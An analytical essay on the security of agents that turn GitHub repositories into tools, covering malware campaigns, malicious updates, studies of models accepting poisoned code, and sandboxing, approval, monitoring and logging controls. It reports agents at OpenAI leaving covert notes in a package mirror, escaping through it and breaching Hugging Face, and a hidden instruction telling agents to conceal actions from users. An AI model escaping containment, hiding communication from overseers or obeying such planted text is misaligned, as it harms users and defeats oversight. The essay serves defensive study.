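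In July 2026, the browser security company Island published evidence of a campaign it calls FakeGit, which involved about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories from some 6,600 profiles (*AgentBaiting*, 2026). About 1,400 of the repositories had an AI theme, and more than 800 of these posed as MCP servers or skills. Skills are packaged instructions, often with scripts, that teach an agent a procedure.

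The attackers copied real projects, imitated the profiles of real developers and wrote convincing READMEs. The instructions led to malware disguised as an installer, which then installed a second program that stole passwords and active browser sessions. One fake repository imitated a collection of skills with more than 67,000 stars. The copy had 63 stars, which could still look respectable to someone who didn't know the original.

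This kind of attack is older than AI agents. Trend Micro's *AI-Assisted Fake GitHub Repositories Fuel SmartLoader and LummaStealer Distribution* describes an earlier campaign that spread the same first-stage malware through supposed game cheats and cracked software. Microsoft (2026) found a separate campaign that targeted developers with fake web projects and job assessments. The newer FakeGit repositories are a greater danger to agents because they imitate the things agents search for, whereas an agent looking for scientific software would rarely have come across a game cheat.

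Island also found more than 600 listings for the fake repositories in public directories, including Glama, LobeHub and MCP Market. It could not determine whether the attackers had submitted the repositories or the directories had indexed them automatically. Some listings reproduced the README, including its link to the malware, so a listing is not evidence that the software is safe.

The campaign's figure of more than 14 million downloads is hard to interpret. It comes from about 200 repositories whose downloads GitHub counts publicly, and it covers the whole campaign, not just the fake AI tools. Techzine's *Fake GitHub projects lure AI agents into malware* points out that not every download led to an infection. Island sells security products, so it benefits from attention to such threats, but it published a list of the repositories and file fingerprints that others can check.

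### What assistants did with the fake repositories

Island asked three assistants for tools without linking to any repository. When it asked Gemini and ChatGPT for a free Walmart MCP server, both recommended the same malicious repository, Gemini as its first suggestion and ChatGPT as the best place to start. The repository had only five stars, so popularity is unlikely to explain the choice.

When asked for a free skill for writing cinematic prompts, Claude Code found one harmless repository and one malicious one from the FakeGit campaign. It recommended the harmless one but presented the other as an alternative, and repeated installation steps that included clicking past a security warning. In other runs, it examined the malicious repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

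*7600 репозиториев на GitHub распространяют малварь SmartLoader* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, describes another test, in which Claude Code cloned a malicious repository and downloaded its files, then judged them suspicious and stopped before running anything.

These tests show that assistants can find and recommend malware during an ordinary search, but not how often they do, because Island doesn't report the number of runs and describes only a few requests. The assistants also mostly passed links or instructions to a person, who could still have noticed the problem. In a conversion system, no person is involved between the search and the installation.

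However, FakeGit's method would work better against some conversion systems than others. ToolRosella installs only the packages that a repository declares, so it might never open the fake installer. ToolMaker's agent works from the documentation, so it is more likely to follow the attacker's instructions. The package that Island examined was also for Windows and would probably have failed in a Linux container. But an attacker targeting conversion systems could easily put the harmful code in the build files or the dependencies instead.

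### A tool that changed after people adopted it

Checking a tool once is not enough if its publisher can change it later. In September 2025, Koi Security found such a change in postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email. According to Le Fil IA's *Les agents IA deviennent un nouveau canal de diffusion de malwares* (2026), the server was harmless up to version 1.0.15, but version 1.0.16 added a hidden recipient to outgoing messages, potentially exposing password-reset emails from about 300 organisations. AI agents write Le Fil IA's articles, so these details deserve some caution, especially the number of organisations.

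A careful review of version 1.0.15 would have found nothing wrong. The update also did not require any change to the tool's name, description or input schema, so a calling agent could have seen the same interface before and after.

A user who had pinned the version at 1.0.15 would have avoided the attack, but pinning also keeps out security fixes. Paper2Agent's locked tools and ToolMaker's snapshots protect against a malicious update, but if a dependency turns out to have a flaw, the flaw remains until someone rebuilds the tool.

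### Malicious code hidden in popular projects

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether models would notice malicious code while turning a repository into an MCP tool. They took harmful Python code from RedCode-Exec, a collection for testing the safety of coding agents, and inserted it into eight popular GitHub projects, including the protein-structure program AlphaFold. A coding model judged whether each piece would fit and disguised it as an ordinary part of the project. Removing cases that posed no real danger left 371 malicious samples.

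They combined each project into one long text file and asked a model to package it as a tool. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether the result contained any sign that the first model had noticed a security problem or designed the tool with security in mind.

On average, the six models failed to reject malicious tools 97.1% of the time. Qwen3-235B had the highest refusal rate, at 7.28% (27 of the 371 samples), while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B each refused only one. Shao and colleagues write that agents failed to reject malicious tools "nearly 93% of the time", but this is the result for the best model.

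The instructions probably made the results worse. They told the model to read mainly the README and use the code only for reference, although the malicious part was in the code. They also called for a finished tool in a fixed format and didn't mention that the model could refuse. Code2MCP's analysis step, which includes a question about hazards, might lead a model to notice more.

The scoring favoured the models, because a model could get credit for adding a general security feature to its tool even if it had missed the malicious code. The low refusal rates are therefore fairly good evidence that these models don't look for hidden malware unless asked, but weaker evidence that they can't find it.

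### Tests on newer models

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on 11 models for their February 2026 report. They again used 371 cases in which an agent searched for a GitHub repository and tried to use one that contained malicious code. They counted an attack as successful if the agent did not refuse and then adopted or ran the repository, and they used Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the outcomes. The two studies share several authors, so this one is more a follow-up than an independent replication.

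The models accepted the malicious repositories in 82% to 95% of cases. Liu and colleagues then added a reminder to treat downloaded code as potentially unsafe and put security first. They also tested the reuse of tools the agents had written themselves.

| Model | Malicious repositories accepted | With reminder | Unsafe tool reuse | With reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 95.0% | 2.7% | 56% | 16% |
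| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 3.1% | 40% | 40% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.7% | 20.8% | 24% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 93.3% | 60.3% | 44% | 32% |
| Qwen3-max | 94.1% | 64.5% | 44% | 36% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 82.1% | 65.5% | 52% | 48% |
| Grok-4 | 94.4% | 70.0% | 48% | 32% |
| Doubao-seed-1-8 | 88.4% | 83.0% | 32% | 32% |
| Kimi-K2 | 88.2% | 86.8% | 40% | 52% |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 89.0% | 89.2% | 52% | 44% |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.1% | – | 44% | – |

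The report omits the prompts, so it is unclear whether these agents were also told to focus on the README. None of the rates for malicious repositories without the reminder equals a whole number of cases out of 371, so Liu and colleagues may have dropped some runs or averaged several.

They also write that the attack success rate was zero for every model before "self-evolution", meaning an agent's changes to its own memory and tools. The zero almost certainly follows from the design of the tests, rather than showing that acquiring tools made safe agents unsafe. An attack on the repository test succeeds only if the agent adopts a malicious repository, and an attack on the reuse test succeeds only if the agent reuses a stored tool. An agent that can do neither must score zero, however careless it is. A better baseline for the reuse test would be the same agent writing new code for each sensitive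 task.

The models in the table date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones. Wu and colleagues tested six models in August 2026, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and found that all six could copy malicious code from one tool into another. That test measures a different mistake, so it doesn't show whether newer models are better at rejecting repositories.

### How much a warning helps

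With the reminder, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from accepting most malicious repositories to rejecting about 97% of them. Both models could evidently respond to danger but did not do so by default. The reminder barely helped Kimi-K2 and Seed-OSS-36B.

Shao and colleagues had found a similar pattern. When they asked models to assess a project's safety and refuse to package it if it was unsafe, the refusal rate rose from 7.28% to 69.0% for Qwen3-235B and from 2.70% to 68.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The older Qwen2.5-72B improved much less. The researchers suggest that a warning leads strong models to apply their code-reading skill to security, whereas weaker models lack that skill. A simpler explanation for part of the increase may be that the new prompt explicitly allowed the models to refuse.

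Liu and colleagues conclude that simple reminders are fundamentally inadequate. This is too pessimistic about screening repositories with the best models, since an improvement from 95% to 3% would be valuable. But a high refusal rate is useful only if the model still accepts safe software, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the 371 malicious samples. Running the same prompts on the clean originals of the eight projects would show whether the models detect the malicious code or just become more cautious.

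A refusal also needs to come before any malware runs. A warning in Code2MCP's analysis step could come too late, whereas ToolRosella analyses the code first and could stop in time. For other systems, the safest change would be to have a model read the code, build files and dependency list before the system installs anything.

### The risk from many repositories

A small chance of accepting something hostile grows quickly when an agent takes in many repositories. If a share $h$ of the repositories is hostile and the agent accepts a share $a$ of those, the chance that it wraps at least one hostile repository out of $n$ is

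$$P = 1 - (1 - ha)^n.$$

Suppose that 1 in 100 repositories is hostile and the agent accepts 93% of the hostile ones, as the best model did in Shao and colleagues' test. Then $ha = 0.0093$, and for 200 repositories

$$P = 1 - 0.9907^{200} \approx 0.85.$$

The agent has about an 85% chance of wrapping at least one hostile repository, and would wrap 1.9 on average. The chance passes 50% after 75 repositories, but is only about 3% for a single task that needs three. The danger is therefore much greater for a service that builds a large shared collection than for one user who makes occasional requests.

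The figure of 1 in 100 is an assumption. For comparison, Wu and colleagues cite an audit that found 157 deliberately malicious skills among 98,380 in public marketplaces, or about 1 in 630. The true share may be higher, because an audit can miss well-hidden code. The share among repositories may also differ from the share among skills. According to Le Fil IA, some of the malicious material included the instruction "Do Not Mention This to the User".

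| Share of hostile repositories accepted | Chance of wrapping at least one in 200, if 1 in 100 is hostile | Chance if 157 in 98,380 are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 93% (no warning) | 85% | 26% |
| 31% (Qwen3-235B with a warning) | 46% | 9% |
| 3% (Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a reminder) | 6% | 1% |

Agents find repositories by searching, so their exposure depends on the share of malicious repositories in their search results, not across all of GitHub. FakeGit's 7,600 repositories are a tiny fraction of GitHub, but its 800 fake skills and servers could be a noticeable share of the results of a narrow search. If all 800 had been among the 76,249 matches for "mcp-server" in June 2026, they would have made up about 1%. FakeGit's real share was probably lower, since many of the 800 were skills and GitHub may have removed some by then. This estimate also leaves out malicious repositories from other campaigns.

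The formula also treats repositories as independent, but attackers often publish many similar copies, and an agent that misses the disguise in one copy will probably miss it in others. For the same average number of hostile tools, a collection is therefore less likely to contain any, but one that does is more likely to contain several.

### What scanners catch

Automatic scanning is an obvious way to check repositories before an agent uses them. Shao and colleagues propose scanning each new tool for vulnerabilities, then having a model check it again whenever an agent wants to reuse it in a new situation. They did not test this proposal.

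Wu and colleagues did test several detectors on the malicious tools they had made, with poor results:

- A blocklist of known tool names missed all of them.
- A code scanner's detection rate fell to 25% after a change to a single line of the malicious code.
- A classifier for prompt injection caught the malicious tools but also flagged 47% of harmless ones.

A false-alarm rate of 47% would be unworkable on a large scale. If the classifier had the same rate on the 98,380 marketplace skills, it would flag about 46,000 harmless ones while finding at most 157 malicious ones. A reviewer would have to examine nearly 300 flagged skills for each malicious one.

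A scanner also has to cover every way that code can enter the system. In *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent that changes its own memory and tools. They report that its built-in scanner blocked only one attack and that all 40 harmful payloads persisted. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a blocked payload should not have persisted. Lin and colleagues attribute the scanner's failures to gaps in its coverage, so the result is weak evidence of how well it recognises malicious code that it does examine.

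Crude malware is much easier to screen out. Island notes that a legitimate skill or MCP server normally consists of readable source code and a manifest, a file that describes the package. The malicious packages instead contained a launcher and a disguised program. A rule that rejects anything requiring a downloaded executable would have stopped them, but not the carefully hidden code in Shao and colleagues' test.

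### Insecure tools that agents write themselves

An agent can also create a dangerous tool without an attacker's help. To measure this, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks, each pair based on a different type of security flaw. The first task in each pair was harmless and encouraged the agent to write a reusable tool. The second was similar, but using the tool carelessly could cause damage.

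In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive into a folder. The second archive might contain a file whose path led outside that folder, so a tool that trusted the path could overwrite something important. A secure tool would check each file's destination before writing it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent's actions in the second task were safe, using examples of vulnerable code as a guide. Shao and colleagues also had people judge the results for two of the eight models. The human and automatic judgements agreed fairly well, with Cohen's kappa values of 0.72 and 0.82 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance).

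The unsafe rate averaged 65.5%, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o, so the paper's claim of "over 76%" is too high even for the worst model. The gap between these two models is only five of 25 cases.

The tool itself was at fault in 34.5% of all cases. In another 31%, the tool was secure but the agent used it unsafely, for example by leaving out a check. Scanning the tool would not catch these mistakes, because the danger comes from using it in a new situation.

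Shao and colleagues also give the example of an agent that wrote a tool to remove personal details from customer records. The tool removed a fixed list of details, such as names and phone numbers. When the agent reused it on medical records, the tool left in ages and postcodes, which can help identify a patient. The tool worked as designed, but medical data needed stricter treatment.

In the later test by Liu and colleagues, unsafe reuse ranged from 24% for GPT-5.2 to 56% for Gemini-3-Pro. A general security reminder reduced Gemini-3-Pro's unsafe cases from 14 to four. No other model improved by more than four cases, and Kimi-K2 got worse by three. Such a reminder may be enough to get a model to treat a stranger's code with caution, but it does not specify which check the model's own tool lacks.

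In these experiments, agents wrote their tools from scratch. Wrappers for repositories can have the same flaws, plus any in the underlying project. Tests for a wrapper should therefore include hostile inputs, such as an archive with a forbidden path, as well as ordinary ones.

### How flaws persist through reuse

A flaw in a stored tool can affect every later task that uses it, and the tool's record of success may make it look more trustworthy. Lin and colleagues call this a capability ratchet, in which the system tends to keep a dangerous tool once it has proved useful.

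One repository can also add several tools to a collection. In ToolRosella's evaluation, repositories produced an average of 13 tools each, so removing one bad tool may leave a dozen others that rely on the same code.

Deleting all the tools from a hostile repository may not remove its harmful code if the agent has copied that code into new tools. Wu and colleagues studied agents that search a library for similar tools before writing a new one, and planted a few malicious tools in the library. Depending on the model, the agents wrote and stored a new tool with the same harmful code in 20.3% to 41.8% of 153 programming tasks. By the end, the libraries contained 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious tools as the researchers had planted.

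The researchers had designed the planted tools to encourage copying, so these rates are for a deliberate attack. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro also copied harmful code in 11.1% of tasks without that encouragement. When the researchers rewrote the planted tools' descriptions to match one type of task, the rate rose to as much as 86.7%, because the agent found the malicious tools more often.

Wu and colleagues also removed the planted tools and let the agents continue. Three of the six models stayed infected. In the fifth round, Qwen3 still produced new malicious tools in 68% of tasks, using copies it had written itself. These copies had new names and came from a trusted agent, so a blocklist of the original tools could not detect them.

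Adding one instruction that discouraged agents from the kind of copying the attack relied on reduced the rate to 6.7% or less. Agents did not complete significantly fewer tasks in statistical terms, which makes the result more convincing than the tests of warnings on malicious samples alone. However, Wu and colleagues describe the instruction as a soft control that depends on the model. They also designed both the attack and the defence, and another attacker could present the code differently.

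Removing a flaw completely requires a record of which tools the agent read or called while writing each new one. With that record, the system can find everything the agent made from a tool that turns out to be malicious. SEARL's links between tools would not be enough, because they don't record where the code came from.

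## Confining, approving and monitoring acquired tools

A company that gives an agent eleven tools can review the code for each one before deployment. If the agent also turns repositories into tools, that review covers only the tools it started with. Lin and colleagues contrast an ordinary agent, whose risk surface stays the same after deployment, with one whose risk surface expands as it acquires tools. Di and colleagues say the trust boundary shifts from a closed, vetted inventory to outside code whose behavior in use nobody has individually reviewed.

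### What reviewers lose

Logs are harder to interpret when agents make their own tools from repositories. Suppose an entry shows that an agent called `predict_structure` with a protein sequence and received a file path. A colleague who wrote that tool by hand can explain what it did, but if the agent converted it from a repository, it may contain thousands of lines of code that no one at the company has looked at.

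Reviewing tools one at a time also misses what they can do together. A tool that reads spreadsheets is harmless by itself, and so is one that posts text to a website, but an agent with both could publish a hospital's patient list. A pool of $n$ tools contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ToolRosella's 1,580 tools form about 1.25 million pairs. Adding a repository with 13 tools, the average in that evaluation, would create another 20,618.

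Nobody can review that many pairs, but an operator can label each tool by what it can reach, such as private data or the internet, and write rules about the labels. For example, a rule might bar a task that has read private data from calling any tool that sends anything out. This would prevent the hospital leak even if no one had thought of that pair. But it would also stop the agent from looking up a harmless fact online after reading a patient's record, and it fails if a label is wrong.

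Some problems appear only over a long series of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model trained for long tasks failed in ways that existing pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, then restored limited access after adding monitoring of whole sequences of actions.

### Limiting the search

An operator can place controls at each stage of the work, starting with the search. Two of the conversion papers propose sensible safeguards, but neither tests them against attacks, so there is no measurement of how often they would stop one. Di and colleagues state that they did not systematically evaluate the safety risks, and Ouyang and colleagues state that they did not try hostile repositories or malicious payloads.

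The simplest limit on the search is a list of approved sources, such as the GitHub accounts of certain research institutes or a specialist software catalogue. This would exclude most imitation projects like those in the FakeGit campaign. It would not protect against an attacker who had taken over a trusted maintainer's account, an accidental flaw, or a bad package that a good project depends on.

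The main drawback of an approved list is that it often lacks software for unusual tasks, which are the reason for letting the agent search at all. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent read any repository but install only from the list, and have it ask a person before installing anything else. The agent could still come across hidden instructions in a README, so it should have no access to private data while it searches.

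### Fixing the version and recording its origin

Git, which GitHub uses to store code, gives each saved version of a project an identifier calculated from its contents. Recording that identifier fixes the exact version of every file in the repository. The operator has to fix the versions of dependencies and model weights separately, or the installer may fetch newer ones the next time it builds the tool.

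Pinning a tool to one version keeps out malicious updates like the one to postmark-mcp, but someone then has to watch for security fixes. Pinning doesn't protect against code that was already malicious, or against changes to an online service that the tool sends its work to, which the service's owner can make at any time.

The operator also needs a provenance record, which shows where the tool came from. It should include the repository's address and version, the reason for choosing that repository, the installation commands, the model that wrote the wrapper and the tests the wrapper passed. Lin and colleagues point out that tools an agent makes for itself have no external audit trail, so the conversion system has to create one.

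A provenance record should come from the conversion system itself, and the agent should be unable to edit it. The traces that coding agents leave on GitHub cannot replace such a record. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) used traces such as co-author labels to estimate how many of 128,018 projects had adopted coding agents, but they note that users can switch off all the traces in commits.

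### Installing without credentials

Ouyang and colleagues isolated the machines that ran their conversions, restricted access to files and limited the running time. If a repository's main function needed an outside service, they allowed connections only to listed addresses and treated this access as a separate condition in their evaluation.

An installation sandbox should also contain no passwords, access keys or browser sessions, so that malware has no credentials to steal during installation. But a sandbox doesn't help much against code that is harmless during installation and attacks only when it later runs on real data, and an attacker may find a flaw in the sandbox itself.

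Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. An agent that keeps acquiring capabilities will need this work repeatedly. For example, some model weights are available only to registered users, so the installer needs an access key. A temporary key that allows only that download is much safer than a researcher's own login.

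### Limits inside the wrapper

Di and colleagues propose two layers of safeguards. The first is a set of controls in the wrapper against three kinds of harm: a biomedical tool leaking data, an old program running a command hidden in its input, and a job using up a shared supercomputer. These controls would limit file access, validate inputs, and check resources before and during each run.

The following wrapper shows simple versions of all three, with `align` standing for any older command-line program:

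```python
import subprocess
from pathlib import Path

FOLDER = Path("/work/job").resolve()

def run_alignment(filename: str):
    path = (FOLDER / filename).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(FOLDER):
        raise ValueError("File is outside the job folder")
    return subprocess.run(["align", str(path)],
                          capture_output=True, text=True,
                          timeout=600, check=True)
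```

`resolve` works out where the file is, so the wrapper rejects a name like `../patients.csv` that leads out of the folder. The wrapper passes the program's name and the file path as separate items, without using a command shell, so a second command in the filename remains part of the filename. The call ends the program if it is still running after ten minutes.

These checks protect legitimate code from bad inputs, but they do little against a malicious repository. The `align` program can open any file the operating system allows, whatever the wrapper has checked. Only a container or similar barrier around the whole tool can prevent this. Di and colleagues list container isolation alongside path checks, but the container provides nearly all the protection against malicious code.

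A time limit on each call doesn't limit the total computing time. An agent that made 200 calls of just under ten minutes each would use about 33 hours, so the operator also needs a budget for the whole task. Strict limits also stop legitimate work. A fluid simulation may need hours, so someone has to decide how long to let it run.

### Approval before high-impact calls

The second layer controls each action. Di and colleagues suggest letting agents run low-risk analysis tools automatically but requiring further checks, such as a resource estimate or user confirmation, for higher-impact tools. They use OpenClaw as an example of a system where tools with very different consequences may look similar to the planner.

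Asking the user to confirm tool calls can catch a damaging call even when the tool works as its author intended. But it misses harm inside a call that looks routine, and each confirmation interrupts the user.

It also requires the system to identify which tools are high-impact. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the coding agent Codex can ask for approval when a connected tool is labelled as having side effects. For a converted tool, a language model normally writes that label. A program that deletes old results to make room for new ones could easily enter the pool labelled as a harmless analysis tool, and a hostile repository could be written to mislead the model.

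A safer default is to treat every new tool as high-impact until tests in a sandbox show which files it changes and which connections it attempts. The operator can then relax this default for tools that only return a result. The tests may still miss behaviour that depends on a particular date or input.

### Reviewing again after a change

An approval should apply to one exact combination of repository, dependencies, wrapper and tool description. If the publisher or the agent changes any of these, the tool should go back for review. The agent's changes matter because repairing a wrapper or merging two similar tools can alter a calculation that a reviewer has already checked. This rule doesn't trigger a review when the agent uses an unchanged tool for something new, such as processing medical records instead of customer records.

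Reviewing updates takes more time as a collection grows. If each of ToolRosella's 122 repositories changed once a month and each review took 15 minutes, the reviews would take about 30 hours a month. Reading only the changed lines saves time, but a small change to a dependency can affect code elsewhere. Operators can reduce the number of reviews by postponing most updates, as long as they have a faster route for security fixes.

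### Why network access is a problem

Cutting off the agent's internet access is one of the best ways to protect private data, because malware then has no easy way to send the data out. But the agent needs the internet to search GitHub and to download repositories, packages and model weights. By default, Code2MCP turns the network off only during validation, so malware that runs during installation could still send data out.

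One solution uses two machines. The first has internet access but no private data or credentials, and the agent uses it to build the tool and save a copy of the environment. The second receives that copy and the private data but has no internet access. ToolMaker's snapshots would suit this arrangement.

The separation has limits. A malicious tool on the second machine could still falsify results or put private data in its reply, which goes back to an agent that may be online. A tool that queries a live database can't work on the second machine.

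Another solution is to put a service between the agent and the internet. OpenAI keeps network access off by default for commands that Codex runs on a user's machine, but lets Codex search a stored index of the web. Using the index reduces exposure to malicious text on live pages, though OpenAI still advises users not to trust the results. The equivalent for software is a package mirror, an internal service that downloads packages from public sites and passes them to the sandbox.

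### A package mirror that gave agents a way out

In 2026, agents at OpenAI broke through a mirror of this kind. OpenAI used it in its research environment so that agents could install packages without contacting public sites directly, but the mirror had internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account of how agents broke into Hugging Face, the site that hosts AI models and datasets. In May, agents in training runs began to leave notes for each other in the mirror, and some reached the internet through a flaw in it. OpenAI rebuilt the mirror in early July after heavy use by agents caused an outage. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation then found another way through, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. Six days later, on 19 July, OpenAI's security monitoring detected the activity that led the company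 to discover the breach.

An earlier warning came in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and gaining internet access. Another came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. OpenAI reports that responders traced it to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

The agents in this incident were powerful models taking a test of hacking skill with reduced safeguards, and some of their tasks may have been impossible. They were not trying to convert a repository, and no hostile repository was involved. An agent looking for glacier software is much less likely to attack its own package mirror. But malicious code in a repository could be written to look for the same kind of route, and almost every conversion system needs some way to fetch packages.

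Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their own models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI has responded with two separate layers of network controls, one around each sandbox and another around the wider group of machines. High-risk code is no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, except through a cached service that some work needs. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach. It wants the barrier to hold even if one part fails. This is the company's own account of the controls. The changes have cost OpenAI money and delayed its research.

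A conversion system could go further and never let the agent contact the mirror. The agent would write a list of packages, a separate program would download and check them, and a fresh sandbox would receive the files. Installation would be slower, because an agent like ToolMaker's often discovers a missing package only after something fails, and each discovery would require another list and another sandbox.

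### People and models as reviewers

Asking a person to approve each action is less safe than it sounds, because people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so this figure alone does not prove that users are careless.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

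Adding human decisions to the classifier's would have helped very little, because people stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through. If either could block a command, together they would have blocked 89.6% of the dangerous commands.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers might be more careful with their own projects. Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to want the classifier to do better. The company does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the experiment. But these problems alone can't easily explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

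OpenAI has a similar system, in which a second agent reviews actions that would cross the sandbox boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its internal use with 10,000 actions. The sandbox permits 9,280 of them without review, and the second agent approves 713 of the other 720. The main agent finds a safer alternative for four of the seven rejected actions, so only three actions end with a question to the user, instead of 720.

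On artificial tests, the reviewer rejected 90.3% of actions in which an agent went too far on its own, for example by weakening security settings. It rejected 99.3% of prompt-injection attacks meant to run code, expose secrets or upload data. That figure fell to 90.2% when the test also included deletion and tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues consider many of the missed cases less serious.

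Even a good catch rate leaves considerable risk over many attempts. If a reviewer catches 89% of dangerous commands and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it catches ten in a row is $0.89^{10}$, or about 31%, so an attacker who can make ten attempts will usually get at least one through. Trębacz and colleagues say that their system does not guarantee security. Both companies' systems stop or hand control back to the user after repeated rejections.

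Both approaches have a more basic weakness with converted tools. The reviewer sees a proposed call, such as a request to predict a protein structure, and may have no reason to object. If the repository's code then alters a file inside the sandbox, OpenAI's reviewer never examines that action. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had created a standing rule allowing some shell commands, and many of these rules covered any Python program. In manual mode, such a rule could let an entire Python repository run without another prompt, but auto mode ignores rules this broad.

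People may oversee agents better if they make fewer, larger decisions. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Many of those rejections probably reflected preferences rather than safety concerns, but the gap suggests that people read plans more closely. An operator could therefore ask a person to approve each repository once, based on a short report of its origin, permissions and test results, and leave routine calls to an automated reviewer. For major changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions directly.

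### Having a model check the code

A model can also read a tool's code before the agent uses it. In tests, the strongest models rejected most malicious repositories after a warning, but weaker models did not. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies unintended flaws instead. Its system, EVOLVE, writes small programs that check whether an agent's actions are safe, and a separate auditing agent examines each program before the system reuses it.

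On average, more than 20% of the new programs contained vulnerabilities, although they were meant to improve safety. The audit reduced the share of risky programs from 44.78% to 8.20% for programming tasks with DeepSeek as the underlying model, and from 15.89% to 1.87% for financial tasks with GPT-4o.

Another language model judged which programs were vulnerable, based on ten common types of flaw. If it and the auditor tend to overlook the same problems, the true rates are higher. The programs were also much shorter than a typical repository. If 8.20% of ToolRosella's 1,580 tools had similar flaws, that would be about 130 tools. An audit is therefore worth doing, but a sandbox is still needed.

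Monitors can also read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while it works. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors were not running on those evaluations. The estimate may be optimistic because OpenAI has improved its monitoring with knowledge of the incident.

This kind of monitoring is useful when an agent plans to do something harmful. It is less useful when the harm comes from the repository, because ordinary code has no chain of thought and the agent may not know what the code is doing. To catch that harm, the operator has to monitor the files the tool opens, the programs it starts and the connections it attempts.

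### A log that leads back to the code

According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, logs help the company's security staff distinguish an attack from an honest mistake. The logs record the original request, tool activity, approval decisions, results and any network decisions. When a security alert flags something unusual, another agent examines these logs and presents its analysis to the staff.

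To work out which code produced a result, an auditor also needs the exact version of everything that ran. The log can identify each part by its hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file changes. An entry for one call might look like this, with invented and shortened values:

```json
{
  "entry": 417,
  "request": "Effect of mutation Q145G",
  "tool": "predict_structure",
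  "repository_version": "9f3c",
  "wrapper_hash": "41ab",
  "environment_hash": "c07e",
  "weights_hash": "77d2",
  "inputs": { "sequence": "output of entry 416" },
  "output_hash": "e5b0",
  "approved_by": "automated reviewer",
  "connections": [],
  "previous_hash": "a18d"
}
```

Suppose a biologist later notices that the predicted structure has one amino acid too few. The auditor calculates the hash of the structure file and finds the matching entry, 417. The input for that entry came from entry 416, a call to the sequence analysis tool. The wrapper version recorded in 416 contains the line that deletes unknown amino acids, which explains the error. The auditor can then search for every other result that depended on the same wrapper.

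The auditor can do this only if the operator has kept the files as well as their hashes. Saved environments with model weights can take up many gigabytes, so keeping all of them is expensive. If inputs contain patient data, the operator can store them separately under stricter access rules and keep only their hashes in the main log.

The last field makes changes to the log easier to detect. If $r_i$ is the content of entry $i$ without that field, and $\|$ joins two pieces of text, each entry's hash is

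$$H_i = \text{hash}(H_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i).$$

Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later hash. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the system should regularly send the latest hash to a separate machine. The agents in the OpenAI incident gained administrator access to an internal research cluster, so keeping the log on the agent's own machine would be a poor choice.

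A log of calls doesn't show when an agent has copied code from one tool into another, so each new tool's provenance record should also list the code the agent read while writing it.

### Who is responsible

A developer who adds an MCP server to a configuration file has clearly chosen that tool, but the choice of an automatically converted tool is spread across several parties. The repository's author published the code, the conversion system selected and wrapped it, the operator gave the system permission to run, and the user asked the question.

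A repository's author can often do little to prevent harm from a tool made from their code. They may not know the tool exists, and common open-source licences offer the code without any warranty. If a project's maintainers accept a pull request from Code2MCP, they take on the wrapper as part of their project. Otherwise, the author has no practical control over how the wrapper works or which agents use it.

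Relying on users' approval would also be unfair, because they usually see only a tool's name and some inputs when they approve a call. Anthropic's experiment suggests that many people miss even an openly dangerous command. Users are still responsible if they deliberately ask for something harmful, but they can't be expected to find a flaw in code they have never seen.

Responsibility for each acquired tool should rest with the operator, because the operator sets the permissions, holds the logs and can switch the tool off. The developer of the conversion system is responsible for defects in that system, such as a wrapper generator that regularly leaves out input checks. Either party's legal liability for a particular harm depends on the applicable contracts and laws, and the logs may be important evidence.

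Someone also needs the authority to act on a warning. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI began writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. An operator with a shared tool collection needs a similar rule for withdrawing a tool from every agent at once, and a named person to tell users which of their past results depended on it.
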